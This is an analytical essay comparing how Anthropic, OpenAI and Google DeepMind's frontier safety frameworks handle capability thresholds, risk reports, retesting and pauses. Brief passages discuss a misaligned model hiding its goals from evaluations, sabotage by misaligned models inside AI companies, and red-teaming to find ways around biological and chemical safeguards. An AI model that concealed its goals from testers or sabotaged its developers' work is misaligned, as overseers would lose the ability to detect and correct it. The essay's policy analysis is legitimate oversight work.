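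Google's rule on retesting has a similar weakness. Google fully assesses a later version of a model only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version. It judges the gain partly from general benchmarks, though it may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. If a model improved much more at a dangerous skill than at everything else, the improvement might not show up in general benchmarks.

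### From thresholds to overall risk

Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below its capability thresholds, which is why it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised with the previous release. The policy required a similar analysis for models above the threshold, so Anthropic did some of the work required for such models without declaring that Opus 4.6 was one of them.

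Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which keeps capability thresholds but now centers on a Risk Report about all the company's publicly released models and some internal ones. For each threat, the report covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

This can be a better way to handle doubt. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, but its safeguards would be strong enough even if it had, the company can make a sound decision without settling the capability question. Under the old policy, it had to spend time on that question anyway.

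The disadvantage of an overall assessment is that it has many more steps, each with its own uncertainty. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rests its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

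Whether four moderate arguments add up to a strong one depends on how independent they are. Say that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each argument would bring a person who started at 50% to that figure. If the arguments are independent, we can multiply their odds:

(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² ≈ 0.018

The combined chance is then about 2%. If all four arguments rely on the same underlying evidence, it stays near 20%. Two of the four concern experience with earlier models and with deliberately flawed training, and another relies on Anthropic's tests of current models. The arguments are probably not fully independent, since a model that could hide its goals from one set of tests might hide them from others too.

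### Whether Anthropic's commitments became weaker

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to monitor its internal AI development, carry out ambitious security research, test its safeguards and models, and publish the results with outside review.

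Critics are right that the commitments became weaker on this point, but they and Anthropic disagree about whether the change was justified. Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

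Its chief executive makes a broader argument for staying at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy them. He thinks this works best when that company is in the lead, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

A weakness of this defence is that every developer can use it. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only lower the risk from 5% to 4%. If all five reason this way, the risk stays at 5%, even if none of them would have accepted that total.

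Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models pose more.

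The policy also commits Anthropic to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving models advanced enough to meet the automated research threshold:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has "strong evidence" that all the others with such models can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

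Doubt can therefore keep a commitment from applying, whereas under the old policy a company unsure about its model had to act as if the model were dangerous. If Anthropic is 60% sure that it has a long lead, for example, it doesn't have clear evidence, so the first commitment doesn't apply. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation exists.

Other parts of the policy became stronger. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that one of these models poses significantly greater risks than any model it has analysed publicly. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Opus 4.

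Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic assesses its own progress, but some are specific enough to check. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to have an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026.

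The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also lets Anthropic show the full version to only 200 employees. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read it, so fewer people can now notice if a redaction hides a weak argument. Anthropic gives confidentiality as the reason, and it still shares a lightly redacted version with the other staff.

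### What counts as a dramatic acceleration

All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and they set it at very different levels.

| Company | Required acceleration | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times the earlier rate | outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports; stronger security and monitoring plans |
| OpenAI (Critical) | 5 times the 2024 rate, for several months | halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards |
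| Google DeepMind | "substantially" faster than in the past | stronger security; safeguards for release and risky internal use |

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On that estimate, it would be unclear whether Anthropic's threshold was met, OpenAI's would clearly be unmet, and Google could decide either way. OpenAI's response is also the most drastic, which is a reason to set its threshold higher. OpenAI has a second test, which a model meets if it works as a superhuman research scientist.

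Anthropic explains its figure with an example. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple their efficiency in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown. This holds even if the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools, so that by keeping it constant they double the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a constant rate is weak evidence of that. Under this rule alone, AI could do most of a company's research without crossing the threshold, so Anthropic's other test matters more. A model meets that test if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five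 times the cost.

### What European and Californian rules add

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The document is the company's own account of its duties, and a regulator might interpret those duties more strictly.

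OpenAI says it considers "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say how large they are. As an example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This stated practice is more cautious than its main framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which only calls for starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

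OpenAI describes its evaluations as state of the art and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. It recognizes that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't show that a model has it. None of this commits the company to a sample size or a confidence level. OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If it published those conditions, outsiders could tell when a decision should be reconsidered.

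**Reporting.** OpenAI writes a report on each covered model and updates it if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it considers an update every six months. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't changed materially, if it plans to release a stronger model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. Under the last exception, the company again judges doubtful cases itself. OpenAI also reports serious incidents to the authorities when the law requires it.

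The legal document sets a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Despite this difference, the legal document's upper two biological and cyber tiers closely match the framework's High and Critical capability thresholds. A model that could help cause a few hundred deaths might therefore pose a risk well within the law's scope and still fall below the High threshold.

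Google's framework covers oversight only briefly, in a single paragraph on governance. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels and tighter security, but criticizes that paragraph as thin and finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Where decisions differed from the rules

OpenAI applied strict controls to Astra before concluding that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, which was more than its framework required. But under the framework, OpenAI also had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

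On 18 August, OpenAI still described that update as future work. Some Astra training had continued under the new security rules, while a significant number of other tasks were on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first Critical model and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI wrote these rules and safeguards while it was assessing the model and preparing to release it, so there was no earlier standard for outsiders to check them against. OpenAI can still argue that they were the required specification.

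OpenAI has since proposed a stricter approach to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

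OpenAI's biology tests also departed from its framework, though less visibly. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI instead counted Astra's refusals as successes, which is cautious but leaves it unclear whether Astra knew the answers.

Anthropic has had more outside review than its policy requires. The policy requires a full review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the automated research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging the conclusions. METR reviewed parts of the reports before Anthropic had announced that any model met that condition. However, although the policy allows reviewers to publish anything except confidential information, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their work in one review.

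The review rule may soon matter more. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Techkoll also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticized Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

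*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of that month so that safety and security measures could keep up. Outside the two situations involving competitors, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, so unless one of those situations applied, the company was stricter than its policy required. It can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which would be harder under a binding commitment.

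A pause in general release doesn't stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally. Amodei wants to slow AI development but still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Holding back a release removes most of the danger of biological and cyber misuse by outside users. It does much less to prevent sabotage by misaligned models, which Anthropic expects in its policy to be a risk mainly inside AI companies in the near term.
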